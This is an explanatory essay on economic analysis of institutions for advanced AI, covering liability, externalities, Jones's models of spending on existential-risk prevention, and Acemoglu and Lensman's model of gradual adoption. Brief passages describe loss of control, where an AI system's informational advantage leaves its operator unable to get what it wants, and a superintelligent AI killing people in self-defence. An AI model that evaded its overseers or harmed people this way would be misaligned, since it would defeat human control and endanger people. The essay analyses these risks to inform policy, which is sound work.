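# Economic analysis in the design of institutions for advanced AI

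## What economists bring to the design of AI institutions

Economists who study advanced AI use economic methods to compare the rules under which companies could build and sell it. They consider who pays for harm, who inspects the developers, how many competitors a market should have, and whether rivals or governments can agree to slow down. Much of this work concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that could change the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

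Consider whether a company should pay for all the harm its AI model does. Suppose a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, and the hospital has to cancel a week of operations. Engineers can find out whether the model made the attack possible, and whether more testing by the frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models) would have caught the weakness. They may also find that the operator (the person or firm that puts a developer's model to use) was at fault, perhaps for switching off a filter. Lawyers can work out who owes a duty to the hospital, what the hospital would have to prove, and whether a court could collect the money.

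Economists ask how each rule would change what these parties do before an attack. If the developer must pay for all the damage, it will test more, but the hospital may put off a security update that would have prevented the attack at a fraction of the cost. If the developer pays nothing, it will test only as much as its customers notice. To choose between the rules, economists need to learn from engineers what testing can catch and from lawyers what a court can enforce.

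Economists use the word "institution" to mean a set of rules and the bodies that enforce them. Examples include the law of damages and the courts, or a testing requirement and the inspectors who can withdraw a licence. Private arrangements also count. An insurance policy sets out who pays, and the insurer enforces its terms by refusing claims.

### The basic concepts

Suppose a developer has a model ready to sell, and another month of testing would cost it $10 million in lost sales. Releasing the model now carries a 1% chance of an accident that would cost other people $3 billion, and the extra testing would remove that risk. The expected harm is the probability times the loss, here 0.01 × $3 billion, or $30 million. If the developer bears none of that harm, it releases the model now to avoid losing the $10 million. The $30 million is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people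 outside the decision that caused it.

Economists compare the developer's choice with that of a social planner, an imagined decision-maker who counts costs and benefits to everyone. The planner would test the model, because testing costs $10 million and releasing it untested does $30 million of harm to others. A Pigouvian tax is set equal to the harm an activity does to others, so a $30 million tax on untested release would lead the developer to test without being ordered to. If the month of testing cost $50 million instead, the developer would pay the tax and release the model untested, and the planner would also release it untested.

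Races between developers have the same structure. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, find it at several levels: researchers see career benefits in moving faster, laboratories want to release products first, and countries want to outdo each other. In each case, a much wider group shares the risk of moving too fast.

Economists often check first whether the person making a decision also bears its effects, and the answer can determine whether there is a case for policy. Korinek (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, applies this test to a world where machines do most work. He argues that if the meaning people find in a job benefits only themselves, they can keep working for low or no wages and the government has no reason to step in. If work also supports social ties and political stability, other people lose when someone stops working,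 and there may be a case for encouraging work. But some other institution might provide those benefits more cheaply, he adds.

Moral hazard is taking less care because someone else bears the loss. Suppose a court would make the developer in the example pay the full $3 billion, but the developer is insured for the whole sum. If the premium is the same whether or not it tests, the month of testing again costs the developer $10 million and saves it nothing.

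The insurer would like to charge developers less if they test carefully, but it may have no way to tell how carefully they tested. Economists call the insurer the principal, the party that relies on someone else's conduct, and the developer the agent, who has private information that the principal lacks. The agent can also be the AI system itself, as in *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a guide for researchers that treats the system's operator as the principal. The guide describes loss of control as the extreme case, in which the system knows so much more than the operator that the operator can no longer get anything it wants from the system.

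Existing theory does not fully apply to AI agents. The guide cites a 2015 result by the economist Gabriel Carroll, who showed that a principal who does not know what actions the agent can take does best with a linear contract, roughly one that pays the agent a fixed share of the output. Carroll's result assumes that no action can severely harm the principal. That assumption fails for an AI agent, and the best contract in that case is an open problem.

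A public good is something that many people can use at once and that its maker cannot withhold from those who did not pay. A published method for detecting when a model deceives its users would be an example. Every developer would gain from it, so each has a reason to wait for another to fund the work, and total spending falls short of what a planner would choose.

Market power is a seller's ability to hold its price above cost without losing its customers to rivals. A company with the only model that can read a certain kind of medical scan can double its fee, and hospitals will still pay. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) lists antitrust and market regulation among eight challenges for economic policy, which range from inequality to global AI governance. Remedies for one of these problems can worsen another. More competition can limit market power, but it can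 also discourage testing, because a company with five close rivals may lose many more sales than a sole supplier would by testing for another month.

### What a model can settle

An economic model is a set of stated assumptions about what people want, know and can do, from which an economist derives conclusions, usually with mathematics. Anyone can check the derivation. The testing example is a very small model in which the developer's and the planner's choices follow from the given numbers by arithmetic.

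But the one-in-a-hundred chance and the size of the harm both came from outside economics. If the chance were one in a thousand, the expected harm would be $3 million, less than the cost of testing, and the planner would release the model at once. Whether the release can be undone is also a question for people outside economics, and the calculation left it out. A developer that can withdraw a faulty model the next day may learn something useful from an early release, but one that publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone can then copy and run) cannot take them back. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* treats this loss of control as an externality that needs a legal remedy.

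The model is still useful because it shows how precisely the risk needs to be known. In the example, the planner's decision changes at an accident probability of one in three hundred, where the expected harm equals $10 million. Engineers only need to agree on whether the risk is above or below that threshold, which is easier than agreeing on the exact risk but still hard for a kind of accident that has never happened.

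Some economists begin by stating the assumptions they take from outside economics. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of AI and human extinction, sets out the possible outcomes of AI development and their probabilities before it compares how well off people would be in each. Assumptions about the economy itself matter just as much. Korinek and the economist Donghyun Suh modelled automation and investment under different paths for AI. In their model, output grew steadily and wages rose when automation was gradual, as it has been in the past. When AI became able to do all cognitive work within 5 or 20 years, output grew more than tenfold and wages collapsed.

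Published forecasts of AI's effect on growth range from modest to explosive. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) attributes this range to differing assumptions, including how many tasks AI can take on, how quickly firms adopt it and whether it speeds up innovation. Economists who agree on the math can still reach very different policy conclusions if their assumptions differ.

### How the field formed

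The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private American organisation whose conferences and working papers reach most of the profession, held its first conference on the economics of AI in 2017. The resulting volume, edited by Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, came out in 2019. It dealt mainly with narrow AI, meaning systems that do one specific task well, and with how machine learning would affect firms, markets and growth.

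General-purpose language models made that scope too small. *Economics and AI Risk* (Siegmann, August 2023) set out a research agenda that included subsidies and restrictions, oversight, competition rules and information sharing, which are largely questions about institutions. A workshop at Asilomar, California, in March 2024 led to a wider agenda by three economists, Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Agrawal of the University of Toronto. Its NBER version, *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025), lists nine "Grand Challenges": economic growth, innovation, income distribution, decision-making power, geoeconomics (the use of economic strength against other states), information flows, safety risks, human well-being and the transition itself.

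Safety is one of the nine, and its questions, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarises them, include how the costs of safety compare with its benefits, what incentives companies have to build safe systems and how markets could strengthen those incentives. The agenda also defines transformative AI more strictly, as AI that raises the growth of total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from all its inputs together) to at least three to five times its historical average. This definition suits economists, who can roughly measure such growth, but it is a poor guide to danger, because a model that helped someone design a pathogen might add nothing to productivity.

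In September 2025 the same three economists brought their colleagues to Stanford for an NBER conference. According to Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Brynjolfsson asked the participants to "suspend disbelief", assume that transformative AI exists and work out what would follow for their own specialties. That was a sensible way to get papers written, but it means that none of them is evidence about whether or when transformative AI will arrive.

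The University of Chicago Press published the volume of sixteen papers in 2026. Most concern work, innovation, knowledge and the organisation of firms. A few come close to the design of institutions: Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton write on concentrated AI markets; Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh on software agents that trade and make contracts; Korinek and Lee Lockwood on taxation once wages shrink; and Chad Jones on how much to spend on reducing existential risk.

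NBER guidelines rule out policy recommendations, so the volume instead offers what its editors call "concrete policy frameworks". An author can derive the best tax under certain assumptions, but leaves others to argue that those assumptions hold and that a legislature should enact the tax.

On 13 July 2026 the three editors, acting outside the NBER, released a statement called "We Must Act Now" with Tom Cunningham of METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. They wrote that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did and in far less time. They listed large-scale job losses among the risks and major gains in living standards among the opportunities. They called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act now, both to understand the economics and to build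 the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer AI towards complementing people.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's announcement, *We Must Act Now* (2026), reported more than 200 signatories, including sixteen Nobel laureates. A Reuters story published in The Standard as *Nobel laureates among more than 200 experts urging action* put the number of laureates at fifteen. Within days, nearly 2,000 people had signed, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*. The signatories included Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson of MIT, Nobel laureates who had long played down AI's threat to jobs.

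The statement mentions "institutions" without naming a particular one. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution objected that the signatories wanted policymakers to act before they had any idea what they were doing, and that those who had steered nuclear power had destroyed it. Acemoglu defended the statement, arguing that the pursuit of human-level AI is in effect a programme for pushing people out of meaningful work and so needs redirecting. Cochrane's objection is hard to answer from the statement alone, because the statement proposes no rule whose costs and benefits anyone could compare. The objection is weaker against a specific proposal that states its assumptions.

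Several of the people involved have ties to the companies that such rules would bind. Korinek is on leave from his university to head Transformative AI Economic Studies at Anthropic, a frontier developer, according to Buie-Moltz's *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy*. Cunningham researched economics at OpenAI until September 2025 and left amid accusations that the company was censoring unwelcome findings, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). Disclosures on the NBER website show that Agrawal owns shares in technology companies and sits on two company boards, and that industry partly funds Brynjolfsson's laboratory. Microsoft helps fund the NBER initiative behind the conference.

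Silicon Canals lists signatories from three frontier developers, all of whom signed as individuals. They include OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, and its economist Ronnie Chatterji; Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean; and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and several of its economists, including Zoë Hitzig. The Decoder noted in *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare* that Demis Hassabis, the Nobel laureate who runs Google DeepMind, did not sign. Chatterji, Hitzig and Korinek also each co-wrote one of the sixteen papers in the NBER volume.

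Signing cost these companies nothing, because the statement commits no one to a tax, an inspection or a payment for damage. It is good evidence that people close to the technology are worried, but not that their employers would accept a costly rule. In the research, ties to the companies matter most for the inputs, such as the chance that a given model causes an accident. Outsiders can hardly estimate that chance without the developers' own test results, though they can check a derivation whoever wrote it.

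## How much to spend on preventing an AI catastrophe

American regulators use the value of a statistical life to decide whether a safety measure such as a crash barrier is worth its cost. This value is what people pay to lower their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, which is about the figure US agencies use.

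In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) applies this price to AI. Suppose AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the next decade or two. A person whose life is worth $10 million should pay up to 1% of that, or $100,000, to remove the risk. That is more than a year of US GDP per person, which is about $85,000. But the payment can be spread over time. If the danger is 20 years away, spending 5% of GDP a year adds up to one year's GDP.

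That sum would be the price of eliminating the risk completely, which no one can do. Jones, an economist at Stanford, therefore built a model in which spending removes only part of the risk.

### The model

One person stands for the whole population. This person has income y and divides it between consumption, c, and safety spending, x. Consumption gives utility u(c), the rest of the person's life is worth V, and β discounts the future. The chance of extinction, δ(x), falls as spending rises. The person chooses x to maximise

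u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV, where c + x = y.

The risk of extinction arises only once, at the end of a period that lasts ten years in the baseline. Another dollar of safety spending reduces consumption now but raises the chance of surviving to enjoy V. At the best level of spending, the loss from giving up the last dollar of consumption equals the gain from the better chance of survival.

To find it, Jones needs a curve that links spending to risk:

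δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending could remove, and α is how quickly spending removes that share. Jones sets α by asking how much of the removable risk would disappear if the country spent a year's GDP on safety. In the baseline, the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. That would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and no amount of spending could lower it below 0.5%.

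With these inputs the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. Jones then varied one input at a time:

| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk without spending is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk without spending is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
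| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

The best share to spend on safety work is lower than in the baseline if the work is either less effective or more effective than assumed there. Weak research reduces risk too little to justify the expense, and very good research removes most of the risk with little spending.

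Under Jones's rule of thumb, the best amount to spend is zero when the product of three numbers is below one: the share of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate (0.5 in the baseline), the number of years (10), and the value of removing all the removable risk, measured in years of income (0.6). The baseline product is 3, so the best amount falls to zero if the risk, the removable share or the effectiveness of spending is a fifth as large.

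Because nobody knows the inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations that drew them at random, with the initial risk between 0% and 2%. The best share of GDP to spend on prevention averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When the initial risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and the best amount to spend was zero in only 13% of the runs.

### A problem with the units

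The baseline result conflicts with the simple calculation it is meant to refine. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person at today's income. It would lower the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at Jones's value of $10 million a life, or about a quarter of the cost.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The equation counts ten years of safety spending but subtracts the utility of only one year's lost consumption. If it also counted ten years of lost consumption, the best share would be zero in the baseline and in every other entry in the table except the last, which would drop from 29.5% to about 5%. The simulations use the same equation, and Jones used it again in slides from August 2025.

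Spending can still be justified under the corrected equation, but only at a higher level of risk. With the other inputs at their baseline values, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. At a risk of 5%, optimal spending is about 8% of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

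The equation also ties the value of the first billion dollars to the effect of spending a full year of US GDP, about $31 trillion, which is a decision few policymakers face. Real research may well start with much better returns than the curve implies, because the most promising projects come first.

Jones's slides end with a smaller proposal, $100 billion, or a third of 1% of GDP, which can be checked without the curve. That is about $294 for each of 340 million Americans. At $10 million a life, the spending is worth its cost if it lowers everyone's risk of death by 0.003 percentage points, or about 1/340 of a 1% risk. Sceptics could argue that $100 billion would not achieve even that, but this is much harder to argue than the case against spending 16% of GDP.

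### How much risk is worth taking

In an earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) left out safety spending and asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In the simplest version of the model, AI raises growth to 10% a year, each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone, and society chooses when to stop using it.

Whether another year of AI is worth the risk depends on the value of a year of life relative to a year's consumption. In the United States today, this ratio is about 6 ($250,000 to $40,000). Another year is worth the risk as long as the ratio is below the growth rate divided by the annual risk of catastrophe, which is 10 if growth is 10% and the risk is 1%. The ratio rises as people get richer, so the expected loss from a catastrophe eventually exceeds the gain from another year of growth.

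How soon they reach that point depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The ratio then reaches 10 only after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the accumulated risk of extinction is one in three. When γ is 2, well-being can't rise above a fixed limit, however much people consume. The ratio then reaches 10 after 4.5 years, when consumption is up 57% and the accumulated risk is 4%.

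Doubling the annual risk to 2% lowers the threshold to 5, which is below today's ratio of 6. Society should then not use the AI at all, whether γ is 1, 2 or 3.

In the 2023 working paper, Jones also modelled a single gamble, taken at the moment society adopts the technology. These are the largest risks of extinction worth accepting:

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
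|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth hardly raises the acceptable risk, because people's utility is already near its upper limit. Longer lives raise it a great deal. In the model, if AI cured enough diseases to halve the death rate, life expectancy would go from 100 to 200 years, and people would accept a more than one-in-four chance of extinction. Jones explains that deaths from disease and deaths from AI are "in the same units", so a person who would otherwise die of cancer can gain by swapping a large risk of death for a smaller one.

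The value of γ therefore matters a great deal. Jones prefers values above 1, which are common in macroeconomics, and finds values of 1 or below unappealing because they imply that any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for unlimited consumption. But γ also determines how fast the value of a statistical life rises with income, which economists have measured. Lashkari's *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* calculates from their estimates that γ lies between 0.3 and 0.8, which would put most people on the side of the table where people accept large risks. However, these estimates come from comparing people at today's incomes, so they provide little evidence about how someone fifty times richer would feel about dying.

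The result on longer lives has a different weakness. It assumes that society must accept the risk now or never get the cures. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds growth that does not come from AI and the option of pausing to work on safety, and it finds a weaker case for accepting high risks. Jones had listed delay as one of the paper's omissions, and a model by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman directly analyzes the value of waiting. The numbers in *The AI Dilemma* can be used for a rough estimate of how much safety a pause must add. If AI would cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, a year's delay raises each person's chance of dying by half a percentage point. Ignoring lost growth, the delay is worth it if a year of safety work lowers the risk of extinction by more than that.

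### Whether the price fits

Both papers treat extinction as the sum of everyone's individual deaths. A 10% chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's risk is 10% either way. Jones notes that many people feel the two are different, and that this feeling could justify more caution.

The price also comes from choices about tiny risks. People who pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death may be unable to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1-in-100 chance, because they need money for expenses such as rent. Jones's model allows for this by making each dollar of lost consumption hurt more than the last. This is one reason the exact baseline is 15.8%, while a rougher formula that ignores the effect gives 40%.

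Jones compares spending on AI risk with what countries have paid to avoid mass death, mainly during Covid-19. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people stayed at home and businesses closed in response to a disease with a mortality risk of around 0.3%. If AI is at least as dangerous, he argues, similar spending could be worthwhile. He admits that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown 4% to be the right amount. Using an earlier model, Jones, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow found that Americans would have given up 28% of a year's GDP to avoid a mortality rate of 0.44%.

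In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) points out that people who stayed at home during Covid mostly protected themselves, and that a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. A country that makes AI safer protects everyone, including people in countries that paid nothing. Chevalier thinks asteroid defense is a closer comparison than Covid. By her estimate, American work on tracking and deflecting asteroids cost at most $3 billion and lowered the chance of the US population being wiped out over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. This implies a value of about $750,000 a life, a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's baseline for a person ten years from now. Europe spends even less per person, and most other countries spend almost nothing.

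Chevalier raises three possible explanations for the low figure: people may care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths, voters may find tiny probabilities hard to grasp, and countries may wait for each other to pay. Public indifference is not a good explanation, since only 9% of Americans in a 2023 survey thought NASA should stay out of asteroid defence. What people spend on safety also doesn't necessarily show how much they value it. A family that buys a $20 smoke alarm has not shown that it values its lives at $20. The asteroid figure measures what people are willing to pay only if another $3 billion would have bought the same amount of safety again, which Chevalier assumes for the calculation but does not claim to know.

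Some catastrophes, such as the mass unemployment and concentration of political power that Lashkari mentions, would not kill anyone directly, so the value of a statistical life cannot be used to price them.

Jones's baseline gives no weight to people not yet born. Counting one future generation, as large as the present one, nearly doubles the share he finds it best to spend, and counting all the generations that might ever live would justify almost any sacrifice. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments should not use the argument from all future generations, because it would demand extreme sacrifices from living people. They hold that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts only the present generation, already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes.

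Caring about the future does not always favour caution. In the working paper on growth and risk, lowering the discount rate makes people less willing to risk catastrophe if AI brings only wealth. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because long lives for a great many future people outweigh almost everything else. That result is hard to believe, and it makes the model a poor guide when the distant future dominates the calculation.

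### What the money would buy

The weakest input is the estimate of how spending affects risk. Jones's simulations treat every value within a wide range as equally likely because the true value is unknown. A commenter on an October 2025 forum post, *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten), objected that the case for more spending depends on how much risk each dollar removes, and added that many people who work on AI safety accuse others in the field of making the danger worse. Jones's curve assumes that risk can only fall as spending rises, so it excludes the possibility that spending increases risk.

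Lashkari considers the case where people dislike not knowing the odds. A common rule then is to choose the plan with the best outcome under the worst plausible odds. This rule leads to more spending if only the size of the risk is in doubt. But if the worst plausible case is one where the risk is high and safety research does nothing, the rule leads to no spending on that research.

Joshua Gans's *I think we will be ok* argues that the only known way to lower the risk is to slow AI down dramatically, and that this will not happen because AI is too valuable. Gans adds that a superintelligent AI would have little reason to kill people who find it useful and so do not threaten it. This second argument applies only to an AI acting in self-defence, not to a person who uses AI to design a virus, which Gans himself thinks deserves more attention. His point that slowing AI would mean giving up something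 valuable is stronger. Lashkari likewise notes that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. If safety means slower progress, it also means lost growth and delayed cures, so Jones's two questions become the same question.

Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models part of this trade-off. A developer divides its computing power among customers, research that makes models more capable and research that makes them safer. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. These effects are far larger than any in Jones's baseline. They depend on how much safety knowledge extra computing power produces, which the model assumes and no one has measured at that scale.

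### What safety work receives now

In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" and suggested at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. That is more than all US private investment in AI in 2025, which was $285.9 billion according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

Nobody publishes an official total for safety spending. *Safety Spending at Scale*, from the unofficial wiki EA Crux Project, gives a rough estimate of $700 million to $1.25 billion worldwide in 2025. Frontier developers account for $400–700 million of it, philanthropists for $150–250 million, governments for $100–200 million and universities for the rest. Even compared with the top of the range, 1% of US GDP is about 250 times as large and Jones's $100 billion is 80 times as large.

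The categories are loose. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a 2026 study of the field's funding, found that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, which is hard to reconcile with the wiki's split. The totals are also growing fast. Longview, which directs donors' money, listed $89 million on its website at the end of 2025 and $266 million by June 2026, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. But even if total spending tripled, it would still be a small fraction of what Jones proposes.

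The best recent figure from inside a company is Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in the week of 13–20 July 2026. The estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published that September, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), so the share does not measure its total effort on safety. The figure also covers only one week at one company, which decided for itself what counts as safety work.

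### What economists need from AI researchers

Economists most need to know the size of the risk. In Jones's baseline, once the units are corrected, the right amount to spend is nothing if the risk is 1% and about 8% of GDP a year if it is 5%, so it matters whether the researchers in the survey estimated the risk correctly. Lashkari lists reasons for doubt: people are bad at judging small probabilities, the wording of questions affects the answers, and critics have accused the survey's organisers of framing it around extinction.

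AI researchers are also better placed to judge how long the dangerous period will last, how much of the risk any research could remove, and whether safety work can go ahead without slowing everything else. None of them can say what $31 trillion would achieve, but they could usefully assess a specific programme, such as $10 billion for methods that detect when a model is deceiving its users. If each life is valued at $10 million, that programme is worth its cost to Americans if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.0003 percentage points, or about 1 in 340,000.

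## How fast to adopt AI while its harms are unknown

Jones's calculations take the odds of catastrophe as fixed. But people learn about a technology over time, and a society that expects to know more in ten years has a reason to hold back today. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to agree on safety rules in the meantime. Economists had almost nothing to say about whether such a pause could be worthwhile.

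In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman of MIT use a model to conclude that society should adopt a risky new technology slowly, sector by sector, and that faster technical progress can be a reason to adopt it even more slowly. Joshua Gans of the University of Toronto replied that this conclusion depends on how people learn about harm, and that a different assumption about that learning favours faster adoption.

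### The case for waiting

The model economy has many sectors, such as schools, banks and hospitals, and each can use an old technology or a new one. The quality of the old technology, Q_O, grows at the rate g_O, and the quality of the new one, Q_N, grows at a faster rate, g_N. A sector produces Q_O with the old technology and αQ_N with the new one, where α measures how well the new technology suits that sector.

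Acemoglu and Lensman call it a disaster if the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses. Their examples include disinformation that damages democracy, mass unemployment and cyberattacks. At the start, people believe there is a probability μ that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it strikes at a rate of λ a year. From then on, each sector that uses the new technology does damage of δQ_N a year, where δ is larger in some sectors than in others. Sectors go back to the old technology if they can, but each has a probability η of being stuck with the new one. For example, schools might be unable to get rid of chatbots even once it was clear that students were learning less.

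Each year without a disaster makes people more optimistic. By Bayes' rule, μ, the chance they give to a disaster, falls by λμ(1 − μ) a year. If μ starts at 20% and λ is 5%, μ falls to 13% after ten years without a disaster and to 3% after forty. The pace of learning is the same whether every sector uses the new technology or none does.

A social planner who discounts the future at the rate ρ should let a sector switch when

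αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left side is the extra output this year. On the right, μλη is the yearly chance that a disaster strikes and the sector can't switch back. The bracket is what a stuck sector loses, which is all the output it would have had from the old technology plus the amount by which damage exceeds the output of the new one. Dividing by ρ − g turns a yearly amount that grows at the rate g into a present value.

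If α and η are the same everywhere, the planner needs only one number, a damage threshold L. Sectors with δ below L should switch, and the others should wait. The threshold solves

(L − α)/(ρ − g_N) = (α − e^(−q))/(μλη) − e^(−q)/(ρ − g_O),

where q is the logarithm of Q_N/Q_O, so that e^(−q) is the old technology's quality as a fraction of the new one's. (This is equation 7 in Acemoglu and Lensman's 2023 working paper and equation 8 in the published article.) L rises as the new technology pulls ahead and as the fear of disaster fades. The safest sectors therefore switch first and the most dangerous ones last.

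### Forty years or sixty

In a numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume 2% annual growth with the old technology, a 4% discount rate and a 20% initial chance of a disaster. They chose 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI researchers, to cover lesser harms as well. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half the sectors using the new technology then cannot switch back to the old one. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The two technologies start out equally good, and the new one improves by either 2.6% or 3.8% a year.

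Solving the equation with these numbers gives the share of sectors that should have switched:

| Quiet years so far | Chance that a disaster is coming | Share switched, 2.6% growth | Share switched, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

In year 20 with the slower growth rate, the new technology produces about 13% more than the old. The chance that a disaster strikes that year and traps a given sector is about 0.21%. In the safest sector, damage would cancel out the new technology's output, so a trapped sector would lose 50 years' worth of the old technology's output. The expected loss is 0.21% of that, or about 10.5% of a year's output. This is less than the 13% gain, so the sector should switch. In the most dangerous sector, a trapped sector would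 lose about 370 years' worth, so the expected loss is 78% of a year's output and the sector should wait.

Surprisingly, the better technology in the table spreads more slowly. The last sectors switch after a little over 40 years with growth of 2.6%, and after almost 60 years with growth of 3.8%, because damage grows along with the technology. Being stuck with net damage that starts at a dollar a year costs $71 in present value if the damage grows at 2.6%, and $500 if it grows at 3.8%, because the faster growth almost cancels out the 4% discount rate. The gain from switching also rises, but by less. In year 30, the new technology is 20% better than the old with slower growth and 72% better with faster growth.

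Acemoglu and Lensman add that waiting a few years loses less of the technology's value when growth is fast, because most of that value then lies far in the future. In the early years, though, adoption is further along with faster growth. Nobody wants a technology that is barely better than the old one, so the first sectors switch in about year 9 with faster growth and in about year 18 with slower growth. After about year 22, adoption is further along with slower growth.

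This result is clever but fragile. If the discount rate is 5% and everything else stays the same, the order reverses, and the last sectors switch after about 32 years with faster growth and 36 with slower. The paradox appears only when the growth rate is very close to the discount rate. The model also can't be used when growth exceeds the discount rate, because the future would then have infinite value. So it can't be applied to the 10% growth in Jones's *The AI Dilemma*, or probably to much of what people mean by transformative AI.

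The result also holds only if the damage is large and grows with the technology. In one version of the model in Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024), damage is a fixed amount, and faster growth then calls for faster adoption, as most people would expect. The same is true in sectors where the damage is smaller than the new technology's output. Acemoglu and Lensman argue that the dangers of AI mostly do grow with its capabilities. This is convincing for cyberattacks but less so for the harm to students who no longer learn to write, since a chatbot that writes passable essays already does much of that harm.

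The case for adopting AI slowly at first is more robust, because it requires only that AI might cause serious harm, that adoption would be somewhat hard to reverse, and that we might learn more by waiting.

### Taxes and temporary bans

Unregulated firms will switch to AI too early if they bear only part of the damage. In one illustration, a firm counts only the square root of the damage its sector would do, so it treats harm worth five times its output as harm worth 2.2 times its output. All sectors then switch by about year 31 instead of 43 with slower growth, and by about year 40 instead of 59 with faster growth.

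A tax on using the new technology can close the gap. If γ is the part of the damage that firms bear themselves, the right yearly tax on a sector is

τ = μλη × (δ − γ)Q_N/(ρ − g_N),

which is the expected harm that its firms ignore. The tax is highest in sectors where switching back is hard and where most of the harm falls on outsiders. Two forces move it over time: growing capabilities push it up, and growing confidence pushes it down. It eventually falls to zero only if λ is greater than g_N, that is, if people learn about the danger faster than the technology improves.

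Suppose a disaster would do harm each year equal to a sector's whole output, beyond the harm its own firms would bear. In the example with slower growth, the tax starts at 36% of the sector's output and falls to 9% after 30 years without a disaster. With faster growth, it starts at 250%, which amounts to a ban because no firm would pay it.

Such a tax requires the government to know δ and γ for every sector. A uniform tax requires less information, but it can't change the order in which sectors switch. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation on social media, which may be disastrous for democracy and profitable for the platforms. A uniform tax would hold back more cautious sectors while the platforms switched first. If the most harmful sectors are always the most eager to switch, the best uniform tax stops every sector from switching until a certain date and then lets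 them all switch at once.

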